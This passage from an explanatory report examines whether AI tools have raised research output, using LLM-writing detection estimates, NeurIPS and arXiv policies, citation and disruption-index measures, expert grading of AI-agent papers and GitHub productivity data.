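The highest estimate is for biomedicine. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for unexpected increases in words that language models favour. Let q be the share of papers that contain such a word, and p the share that would have contained it without language models, extrapolated from 2018–2022. If AI-assisted papers make up a share β of the total, and every one of them contains the word, then:

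q = (1 − β)p + β, so β = (q − p) / (1 − p)

Some AI-assisted papers won't contain the word, so this estimate of β is a lower bound. For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, q was 50% and p was 33%, so AI use was at least 25%. Searching for a set of such words at once raises the estimate to 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that biomedical researchers use AI nearly four times as much as computer scientists. Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if a model touched any part of it, Liang and colleagues count sentences, and Pangram detects only passages that look machine-written. Even similar methods can produce different estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies that estimated 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts in early 2024, because the researchers had used different models and prompts to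 create their examples of AI writing.

All of these estimates measure writing, so a researcher who does 30% more research could have the same share of AI text as one who splits her old research into 20 papers.

### Does polished writing still indicate good research?

Readers have often taken sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, since both take effort. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether this still holds for preprints posted from 2023 onward. They scored each text for complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

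Papers that the study's detector flagged as LLM-assisted had more complex writing on average. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among unflagged papers, but a lower chance among flagged ones. This reversal appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and with other measures of style, such as promotional language.

Publication by mid-2024 is a weak measure of quality. A preprint from January 2023 had about 17 months to get through peer review, while one from May 2024 had a few weeks. LLM use was rising over the same period, so flagged papers tended to be newer. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for field and month of posting, which addresses the simplest form of this problem. But the measure still counts a paper under review at a slow, demanding journal as a failure and one published in a quick, undemanding journal as a success. It also counts papers as failures if their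 authors never meant to publish them formally.

Their check on machine learning papers avoids the deadline by using reviewers' scores instead of publication. The scores came from about 28,000 reports on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and they showed the same reversal. A reviewer who recognises chatbot prose may dislike the paper for that reason, but the scores are at least a direct judgement of each paper.

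Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. The most complex flagged papers may instead be the ones whose authors edited the model's draft least, and careless editing may go with careless research. Either way, the reversal comes from comparing flagged papers with one another, so it doesn't show that flagged papers were worse than unflagged ones on average or how many had little to report.

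A later comparison suggests that any difference in quality is concentrated in the most extreme cases. Li, Wan and colleagues ranked ICLR papers by how AI-like their abstracts were and divided them into ten groups. Acceptance rates were roughly the same in the first nine groups and lower in the tenth, which had the most AI-like abstracts. If AI drafting usually meant empty research, the rates should have started to fall well before the tenth group.

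### The NeurIPS position papers

A position paper argues for a view and often needs no experiments. Writing is a large part of the work, so AI drafting could make it easier to produce more of these papers. For 2026, the NeurIPS position paper track required authors to write the text substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes, but allowed them to use AI freely in the research.

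The organisers then ran Pangram on the submissions. Pangram cuts a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it puts the probability of AI text above 75%. It flagged every window in 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%). NeurIPS explains that even these submissions may include human writing, because a flagged window can contain both human and AI text.

To see how much this mattered, the organisers repeated the test with windows of about 100 words:

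| Window size | At least 50% flagged | At least 90% flagged | 100% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 250–350 words | 70.5% of papers | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.16% |

With smaller windows, the headline figure for the same papers falls by a factor of 13. But smaller windows can make the figure too low. The organisers also tested ten papers that ChatGPT had written in full. With 100-word windows, Pangram flagged 91% of the text on average, and none of the papers scored 100%. A 4,000-word paper has 40 such windows. If Pangram catches each with a probability of 91%, independently of the others, it catches all 40 only about 2% of the time. A count of papers with every window flagged is therefore a poor measure of AI use, because it depends heavily on the number of windows. The share of papers with at least half of the text flagged is much more stable.

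Pangram passed some basic checks. It scored all 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability below 50%, which is correct because those papers predate ChatGPT. When the organisers had ten human-written passages proofread or lightly copy-edited, Pangram didn't flag them, but it did flag passages written entirely by a model. Ten passages is a small sample, but with the 2022 papers it makes false positives an unlikely explanation for the result.

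With the standard windows, the share of position papers that scored 100% rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026. In the datasets and evaluations track, it rose from 0.4% to 2.1%. Position papers remain far above the rest, so 28.2% isn't a good estimate for machine learning papers in general.

The organisers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and requested evidence that another 123 had followed the policy. For papers with scores somewhat below the highest band, they also considered whether an author had submitted several solo papers. This suggests that a few people may have used AI to submit many position papers each, though NeurIPS doesn't report how many did.

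The organisers made these decisions to enforce a rule about writing and did not claim to have judged the arguments. They accept that an author could use a model only to rephrase their own ideas and check every line of its output, but say readers can't distinguish this from careless use. The score doesn't measure the quality of a paper, so a good argument dictated to a chatbot could score 100% and a pointless paper written by hand would score zero.

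Detectors are particularly unreliable at distinguishing AI-generated text from human text that AI has refined. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. One classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as human text refined by AI, while the other put these shares at 5% and 61%. They differed less on the share of purely human reviews, at 44% and 34%. The distinction between generated and refined text is the one that matters for paper counts, because a refined paper is more likely to contain the author's own research.

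Detectors also miss a lot of AI text in mathematical papers. Huang and colleagues had leading models write missing passages for such papers. The version of the Pangram detector that NeurIPS used caught 58% of the AI-written prose and only 13% of the proofs. A theoretical machine learning paper could therefore contain much more AI text than a detector finds.

### arXiv's rules on reviews and unchecked AI text

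arXiv announced its restriction on computer science review articles and position papers on 31 October 2025. Reviews summarise other people's work, and a language model can draft one without the author doing any new research. HKUST Library, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those with no new results. According to The Decoder, arXiv complained that many of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies. Formally the rule wasn't new, because arXiv had never officially accepted such papers and moderators had let them in at their discretion.

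arXiv published no figures to support the decision, so Elazar and Antoniak looked for some. They found that reviews (a term in which they include position papers) were indeed more likely to contain AI text. Pangram flagged 43.3% of them in 2025, against 23.3% of other computer science papers. But there are far fewer reviews. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers from 2025 were AI-assisted, so reviews made up only about 15% of the total. They conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. However, they could study only the papers that arXiv had posted, and reviews may make up a larger share of the ones that moderators reject.

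The rule affects some subjects far more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society as reviews, compared with 15.8% in Artificial Intelligence, 5.7% in Machine Learning and 2.4% in Computer Vision.

These shares help show how much growth the rule may have hidden in Contaldi's figures for 2026. If all reviews had disappeared from cs.LG once the rule took effect, the category's other papers would have grown by about 33%, compared with 25.3% for the category as a whole. Under the same assumption, other papers in cs.AI would have grown by about 69%, compared with 42.7% for the whole category. Both estimates are upper limits, because authors can still post reviews that a journal or conference has accepted. But they give another reason to think that growth in the AI categories may have sped up in 2026.

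arXiv added a penalty for careless AI use in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich announced that authors would receive a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a model's output, as 404 Media reports. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the chatbot. One of Dietterich's examples, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), is a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers from their experiments. After the ban, authors must get their papers through peer review before arXiv will take them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement depends on the reason for the suspension and typically ends after three such papers.

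According to The Next Web, the ban still allows authors to draft, edit and analyse data with AI. It targets papers whose authors may not have read them, which are the clearest case of output without findings. It does little to stop people from splitting one study into three papers, because someone who does this and checks every reference leaves no evidence that the papers went unread.

Enforcing the ban may be difficult. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that arXiv would have to judge thousands of papers a year and handle the appeals. He relied on a study by Zhao and colleagues, which found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. He argues that authors will have little reason to change if arXiv punishes only a few cases.

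Sigurðsson also said that some people have listed whole research collaborations as coauthors without telling them. Under full counting, each of those scientists would gain a paper they had never seen, which would raise output per researcher.

### Good research by people who struggle with English

If writing time was limiting researchers' output, a rise in papers can be larger than the worked case allows and still be entirely real. Suppose another researcher also needs 200 hours of research per paper, but 250 hours to write it in English. She finishes four papers a year. If a language model cuts her writing time to 30 hours per paper, she finishes 7.8, the same as her colleague. Her annual research time nearly doubles along with her paper count, from 800 hours to 1,565, and each paper has as much research behind it as before.

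AI use is most common where English is likely to be a burden. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of it in 72% of biomedical papers in 2025 from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and in 37% of those from countries where most are. South Korea had the highest estimate, at 85%, and the United Kingdom the lowest, at 28%. Kusumegi and colleagues also measured larger output gains for authors likely to find English hard. Together, these findings are the best argument against treating LLM-assisted papers as padding. They aren't conclusive, because AI drafting also makes it easier to split results across several papers, and pressure to publish differs between countries.

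A detector can make matters worse for these authors by misclassifying their own writing as AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (Liang, 2026) describes tests in which seven early detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native speakers taking an English exam as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Those detectors are now several years old, and the result may not apply to Pangram. ICLR uses detectors only to decide which papers need a closer look, and rejects a paper only if a person finds concrete evidence such as an invented reference.

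Kusumegi and colleagues also worry that if good prose no longer helps reviewers pick out good research, reviewers may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would make it harder for researchers at little-known universities to get their work accepted, including some who can now write it up in fluent English for the first time.

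## What do quality-weighted measures show?

Weighting each paper by its quality is the obvious way to correct for padded papers. Most of the available weights rank a paper against others from the same field and year, so they are useful for comparing groups of researchers but can hardly show that a whole field has sped up.

### The ratio that papers stand in for

Economists have a definition of the thing that papers per researcher is meant to approximate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write it as:

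research productivity = number of new ideas ÷ number of researchers

Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues measure them by their effects. They define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. For the whole US economy, the denominator is the "effective" number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the earnings of highly educated workers and so includes spending on things other than salaries.

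The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Measured this way, research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. If every chip researcher had published two papers a year throughout, papers per researcher would have stayed flat despite this decline.

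Applying the definition to machine learning would require a numerator that measures progress consistently from year to year and a denominator that includes computing as well as people. The weights below are attempts to approximate that numerator using information about the papers.

### Conference acceptance

Counting only accepted papers gives a weight of one to each paper that passes review and zero to the rest. The trouble is that the share that passes depends mostly on custom and capacity. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, calculated acceptance rates for the main tracks of AI conferences from 2021 to 2025:

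| Conference | Mean acceptance rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 25.5% | 0.5 |
| CVPR | 24.1% | 1.3 |
| ICLR | 31.2% | 1.3 |
| ICML | 25.2% | 2.8 |
| AAAI | 20.6% | 3.2 |

Shan and colleagues call the stable acceptance rate an implicit policy choice. When the rate is stable, accepted papers increase with submissions, whether the submissions are getting better or worse. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, more than double the roughly 2,330 it would have accepted from its 9,122 submissions in 2021 at its average rate.

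Weak papers can raise the number of papers that other researchers get accepted. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions and accepts 25% of them, or 2,500. The next year it receives 10,000 papers of the same quality and 10,000 worthless ones drafted with AI. If reviewers reject all the worthless papers and the conference still accepts 25% of submissions, it accepts 5,000 of the good ones. The researchers who wrote the good papers now have twice as many accepted on average, even though their work hasn't changed.

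Organisers can prevent this by accepting a smaller share of papers, and ICLR may have started to. It accepted 27.4% of all submissions in 2026, below its recent average. The rate was 38.9% among the 13,763 papers that stayed in until they received a decision, so a comparison that mixed the two definitions would be off by more than 11 points.

Acceptance is also a noisy judgement of any single paper. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. (At an acceptance rate of 25%, these are the same finding. Half of the accepted papers is 12.5% of submissions, and an equal number of rejected papers would take their places.)

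Because review decisions are noisy, resubmitting a rejected paper can get it accepted without any improvement in the research. A borderline paper with a 25% chance at each conference has a 58% chance of being accepted within three attempts. If AI tools make it easier to revise and resubmit, people who use them for this will get more acceptances from the same research.

### Reviewers' scores

Reviewers also give each paper a numerical rating, which carries more information than a yes or no. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each paper and review a language model had written, and classed a text as LLM-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

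| Average rating | Review without detected AI | LLM-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Paper without detected AI | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

Reviewers who wrote their own reviews rated LLM-assisted papers almost one point lower, or slightly more than half a standard deviation. But only 3.3% of papers at the latest conference in the data crossed the threshold for counting as LLM-assisted, so this result describes the heaviest or least careful users. In Li and colleagues' data, ICLR acceptance rates likewise differed only for the most AI-like abstracts.

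*Science or Slop?* (2026), which built a sample of ICLR 2026 submissions, describes those with a high share of AI text as mostly rejected and rarely on arXiv. If the same is true at other conferences, it may help explain why submissions to ICML doubled while arXiv's machine learning category grew by only about a quarter.

Sharma and colleagues point out that less experienced authors may use AI more and also produce weaker work for other reasons, so the lower ratings don't show that language models made the papers worse. The same doubt applies to Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that LLM-assisted papers with more complex writing tended to score lower.

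Adding up reviewers' ratings is a poor way to measure total output, because a paper rated 6 isn't worth two papers rated 3. Reviewers also judge a submission against what they expect of a good paper that year, so the average rating could easily stay the same even if every submission improved.

The reviewers who rate papers now use AI too. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), a language model generated over 21% of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, although detectors disagree widely on this share. Sharma and colleagues concluded that LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient to weak papers. These reviews added 0.63 points to the rating of an LLM-assisted paper and only 0.25 to that of other papers. The researchers attributed this gap to leniency rather than favouritism, because LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. For comparison, they also generated reviews entirely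 with a model, and the ratings in these were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad.

Estimates of how AI-assisted reviewing affects acceptance decisions vary. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 higher than human reviews of the same paper and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. A randomised trial at ICML in 2026 provides better evidence of a policy's effects. It assigned papers and reviewers either to a rule that banned language models in reviewing or to one that allowed limited use. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that the permissive rule made reviews 5.5–7% longer but left scores and decisions almost unchanged. Some reviewers may have ignored the ban, which would have made the two groups look more alike.

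Even with scores unchanged, reviewers may be paying attention to different things. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR mentioned originality noticeably less often than other reviews. If the worry is that AI produces more papers with less substance, originality is the most important thing for a quality weight to capture.

### Citations

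Analysts traditionally weight papers by citation count. Citations are convenient because researchers already produce them in the course of their own work, but they take years to accumulate. Analysts commonly wait five years, until 2028 for papers from 2023 and until 2031 for papers that agents helped write in 2026.

Citations also inflate. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) estimates that the total number of citations in the scientific literature grows by about 5% a year, because there are more papers and each has a longer reference list. The median paper of the 1980s received two citations in its first five years, compared with nine for the median paper of the 2000s. In *Nature*, the average reference list grew from 7 items in 1970 to 51 in 2020.

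Citations per paper rise quickly in a fast-growing field, even if the cited papers are no better. Suppose a field published 1,000 papers last year and every new paper cites ten of them. If the field publishes 1,000 papers this year, last year's papers receive an average of ten citations each. If it publishes 1,500, they receive 15. Last year's papers then look 50% better by this measure, whether the extra 500 papers are excellent or an AI agent wrote them quickly.

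The standard correction for citation inflation is to divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The average paper then scores exactly one in every year, so a field's total score equals its number of papers, and its score per researcher equals its papers per researcher. The corrected measure therefore can't show whether a field's papers are getting better on average.

### Scientists who use AI methods

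Citations are better suited to comparing groups within a field. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, since accepted by *Nature*) compared scientists who used AI with those who didn't, using 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1.6 times as many citations per paper.

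Hao and colleagues measured the use of AI as a research method, such as training a neural network to classify cells, so their results aren't direct evidence about the effects of ChatGPT. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts whether a study used AI, and it found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. A biologist who has ChatGPT draft every paper wouldn't count as a user of AI unless the title or abstract mentioned it. The most common techniques include support vector machines, a way of sorting data into classes that long predates language models. Hao and colleagues date the machine learning era from 1980 to 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022 and generative AI from 2023 onwards, and they call their results for the latest era preliminary. They also left out computer science and mathematics, so the study doesn't cover machine learning researchers.

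Selection could account for much of the threefold difference. Well-funded groups with large datasets are more likely to try AI methods and would publish more anyway. Researchers who publish more are also more likely to be counted as AI users, since one AI paper is enough to qualify. The same effect is present in the studies of language-model users.

In a hypothetical group of 100 scientists, 90 write one paper each over some period and ten write 11 each. If 0.75% of papers are labeled as AI at random, a scientist with one paper has a 0.75% chance of being counted as a "user", and a scientist with 11 papers has an 8% chance. The users then average 6.4 papers and everyone else averages 1.9, a ratio of more than three to one, even though the label is meaningless. I chose these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, but real publication records are skewed in the same direction.

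To check for selection, Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and also looked at those who published continuously over many years. The advantage remained in both cases. They read this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Matching on early careers doesn't remove the mechanical effect, which operates in the later years, when people become AI users.

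The study's other main result is that batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. To measure range, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely each batch spread. Because the figure compares two kinds of paper, it doesn't mean that the range of science as a whole shrank by that amount. The pattern held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI research concentrates on topics with plentiful data. If so, citations would partly reward working on a crowded topic, where more people are available to cite each paper.

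### Top-percentile papers

Another common measure counts only the papers among the most cited 1% or 10% of their field and year. It resists padding by individuals better than a plain count does, because a weak paper adds nothing to its author's total. For a field as a whole, it fails completely. Take a field with 5,000 researchers:

| What happens | Papers a year | Papers in the top 1% | Top papers per 1,000 researchers |
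|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Everyone writes twice as many papers, all as good as before | 20,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Everyone adds as many worthless papers as good ones | 20,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Everyone writes as many papers as before, each with twice the progress | 10,000 | 100 | 20 |

The number of papers in the top 1% is always the total number of papers divided by 100. It would therefore double if researchers doubled the total by adding worthless papers, but it wouldn't change if they published the same number of papers and made them twice as good.

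The measure can still be useful for comparing groups within the field. If 2,000 of the 5,000 researchers use an AI tool and write 60 of the 100 top papers, they have 30 top papers per 1,000 researchers, while the others have about 13. That would be a real difference in success, though the better researchers might have been the ones who adopted the tool. The slightly higher impact factors that Filimonovic and colleagues found for social scientists who use AI are also relative.

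Counting a fixed number of papers, such as the 100 best each year, doesn't help, because the total can't rise and papers per researcher fall whenever the field grows.

### The disruption index

Some analysts want to know whether a paper changed the direction of research, which a citation count doesn't reveal. The disruption index tries to measure this from the pattern of citations. It sorts later papers into three groups:

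- Nᵢ papers cite the paper in question but none of the works in its reference list.
- Nⱼ papers cite both the paper and at least one of those works.
- Nₖ papers cite at least one of those works but not the paper.

The index is then:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

The disruption index, D, runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that later papers tend to cite a paper without citing its sources. Suppose that over five years, 30 papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its sources, and 60 cite only its sources. Then D = (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2.

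Now suppose the paper had also cited one famous work, and that 900 other papers cite that work but not this paper. Nₖ rises from 60 to 960, and D falls to 20 / 1,000 = 0.02. The index has dropped by 90%, even though the research and its citation count are the same.

Petersen and colleagues criticise the index mainly because Nₖ grows relative to the other terms as reference lists lengthen across science, which pushes the index towards zero. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) made the same argument a year earlier. Petersen and colleagues compare the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which cited six works and has an index of 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which cited 452 and has an index of −0.017. The second figure is not a plausible measure of the genome project's effect on the direction of biology.

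The dispute matters because Park and colleagues reported, in a much-discussed 2023 *Nature* paper, that science and patents had become steadily less disruptive. According to Petersen and colleagues, a reanalysis by Holst and colleagues found that the databases were missing references for many older papers. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum disruption score of 1, and enough of these errors in the early years can produce the entire decline. Petersen and colleagues' own analysis, which adjusts for the length of reference lists, found a slight increase in disruption from 2005 to 2015.

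Some modified versions of the disruption index agree better than the original with other evidence of a paper's importance. But Leibel and Bornmann (2023) conclude in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* that the indices need more validation before anyone uses them to evaluate research.

With a five-year window, the index has no complete values for papers from 2023 onwards. AI drafting may distort those values once they are available. A tool that pads reference lists with a field's standard works would lower the index of every paper it was used on, and the fall would look like a loss of originality.

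### Results and errors inside the papers

All these measures depend on how other people respond to a paper, whereas Brand's counts of figures, tables and theorems come from the papers themselves. None of these counts rose per paper after ChatGPT's release, and the number of theorems per 10,000 words didn't rise either. The share of papers that link to a code repository kept rising, but no faster than before.

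These counts are crude, but unlike citations they are available at once and don't depend on a ranking. Fractional output in Brand's fixed cohort was roughly flat. If the cohort's papers, like the rest of his sample, contain about as many results each as before, then results per researcher were also roughly flat, at least until 2025. Language models could still have improved each result, or split one large theorem into several small ones.

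Brand also tested whether newer papers contain fewer errors of the kind that AI can catch, as he expected they would if researchers were using AI to check their proofs. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, review some of them again. The error rate didn't fall. If anything, it was higher in 2025 than in earlier years, and part of the increase came from algebra slips and other errors that seem easy to fix.

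The test relies on an AI judge, and Brand didn't verify the errors himself. He argues that the judge needn't be perfect because the test only measures whether authors had removed the errors that such a model would flag. This assumes that the model is equally strict with old and new proofs, which may not be true. GPT-5.4 often flagged missing or unclear steps, so a change in how people write proofs could raise the rate of flagged errors without any change in correctness. The model may also have seen many of the older papers in training and so flagged fewer errors in them. Either effect could produce a small rise in 2025.

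The proofs come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, statistics and theoretical physics. Most machine learning papers report experiments, where comparable errors would be, for example, a weak baseline or a bug in the code. The data also stop before 2026, when paper counts in mathematics began to rise sharply. Brand also had GPT-5.4 rate the novelty and importance of theorems. The ratings showed no improvement, but he doesn't trust AI judges on those questions.

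### Originality

Novelty would be the most useful quality to measure, but most automated measures of it are poor. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) tested several on 344 papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023, chosen because reviewers had found them especially novel or especially unoriginal. Nearly all of the novel papers had been accepted and nearly all of the others rejected, so a measure that worked should have predicted the decisions easily. When a randomly chosen accepted paper was compared with a randomly chosen rejected one, three of the measures ranked the accepted paper higher 45% to 55% of the time, about what chance would produce, and a fourth did so 83% of the time.

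Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, asked the narrower question of how much of a paper's text closely resembles recent work by other people. They took 300 papers a year from each of eight fields, including machine learning, and compared each paper with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. Keeping that number fixed prevents growth in the literature from creating more matches. A passage counted as a match if it was close in meaning to an earlier one and shared at least six specific terms with it. They excluded passages that shared a run of five words with the earlier one, which would suggest copying.

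Across the eight fields, matched passages made up 0.43% of the text in 2015–2020 and 1.34% in 2025, about three times as much. In machine learning, the share rose 2.8-fold with generic technical passages filtered out and 3.4-fold with them included. The levels are low because each paper was compared with only a small sample of the literature, so the change is more informative than the percentages themselves.

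Language models plausibly explain part of the increase, since they tend to produce conventional phrasing. They can't explain all of it, because the best-fitting start is 2021, before ChatGPT. A paper can also describe a new finding in familiar words, so similar wording doesn't necessarily mean the ideas are old. Doron-Arad and Mossel therefore had a language model check whether matched passages made essentially the same scientific claim. It found 139 such pairs in 2025, more than five times the yearly average for 2015–2020. The check compared single passages, so a paper's main contribution could still be new even if some of its claims aren't.

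Brand found something similar in abstracts, which have been growing more alike for years. In cs.CL, the language category, the similarity jumped as soon as ChatGPT came out. He attributes the jump to language researchers turning to the study of large language models. ChatGPT's release changed both the tools that researchers use and the topic they work on, which complicates any measure of originality in machine learning since 2023.

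### Two AI-written papers, graded by experts

Kirgis and colleagues avoided proxies by asking experts to judge AI research on questions the experts knew well. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then graded the results.

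They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, and when AI reviewers criticised the drafts, they added caveats instead of trying a different approach. Both ended up with negative results that the evidence didn't support. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

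Each agent run produced a complete, formatted manuscript in under a week on a question that had taken the human authors months. If posted to arXiv, each manuscript would have counted as one paper, the same as the human paper it was modelled on. The experts found a few minor results of interest in the manuscripts but no substantial progress on the questions.

The study also shows why AI judges need checking. The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear reject. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

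Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. They graded no human papers for comparison, and most human submissions to NeurIPS fail too. The study also did not test the more common arrangement, in which a researcher chooses the direction and an agent does the coding and drafting. The failures the experts described were mainly of judgement, which the researcher would supply in that arrangement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

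## Do code releases and patents per head show faster research?

Machine learning researchers write a lot of code to prepare data, train models and compare results, and language models are good at writing this code. If AI tools speed up research, the change should therefore appear in code sooner than in papers. Code also provides more frequent data, since a researcher may post two papers a year but edit her code several times a day, and the code-sharing site GitHub keeps a dated history of the edits.

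Deciding what to count is difficult. A programmer on GitHub saves a group of related edits as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review her commits and merge them into the main version of the code. Each project has its own repository, and its maintainers occasionally package the code as a numbered release for other people to use. A tool could multiply the lines of code written but barely change the number of releases.

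### How the gain shrinks between writing and shipping

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gain at each stage for more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub records and Microsoft's internal data on its assistant, GitHub Copilot. They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents such as Claude Code edit and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents such as OpenAI's Codex work on a task unsupervised and return a pull request.

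They paired each adopter with a similar developer who never adopted the tool and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. People tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so the comparison group had to be busy too. Using activity from the previous year avoids comparing adopters with developers who were using AI privately, but the results could also reflect anything else that changed between the two years. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

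| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI tools raised commits by about 180% but releases by only 30%. Both figures add together estimates from different people, since the autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025. No group of developers went through all three steps. The release total also omits autonomous agents, because the researchers couldn't isolate their effect on releases. Without those agents, the estimated increase in commits is 145%, which is still far more than the 30% for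 releases.

The release figure is the least reliable in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which is 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 Claude Code users. Of the three supervised tools with separate estimates, only Claude Code shows a clear gain (29%) in releases. The estimates for GitHub's agent and Codex are close to zero.

The 180% is also an average of each person's percentage change, which differs from the change in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55% but the total rises by only about 11%. The difference matters here because the least active developers gained most. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. Weighting each quarter by its earlier output reduces the gain from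 supervised agents from 109% to about 70%, and the sum for all three generations from 180% to about 104%. Papers per researcher is total output divided by the number of people, so the lower figure is the better comparison.

To check whether adopters were just in a busy spell, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Commits jumped after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, but the effect faded. After people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, commits settled about 23% higher. Docker may itself increase commits, so they treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias from busy spells. Most of the gain in commits from agents remains after allowing for a bias of that size.

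They explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review. If output at one stage grows by a factor g and the human work stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

[θ × g^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the weight on the previous stage's output, and ρ reflects how easily that output can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, so extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, gives about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Setting g to infinity, so that code is unlimited, also gives about 9%. In this model, a tool that only writes code had already delivered nearly all its possible benefit in 2022.

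The formula has two parameters fitted to five data points, which is weak evidence for a law, and it assumes that people don't spend the time they save on the later stages. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with the later stages, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools improve.

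### More apps, but no more downloads

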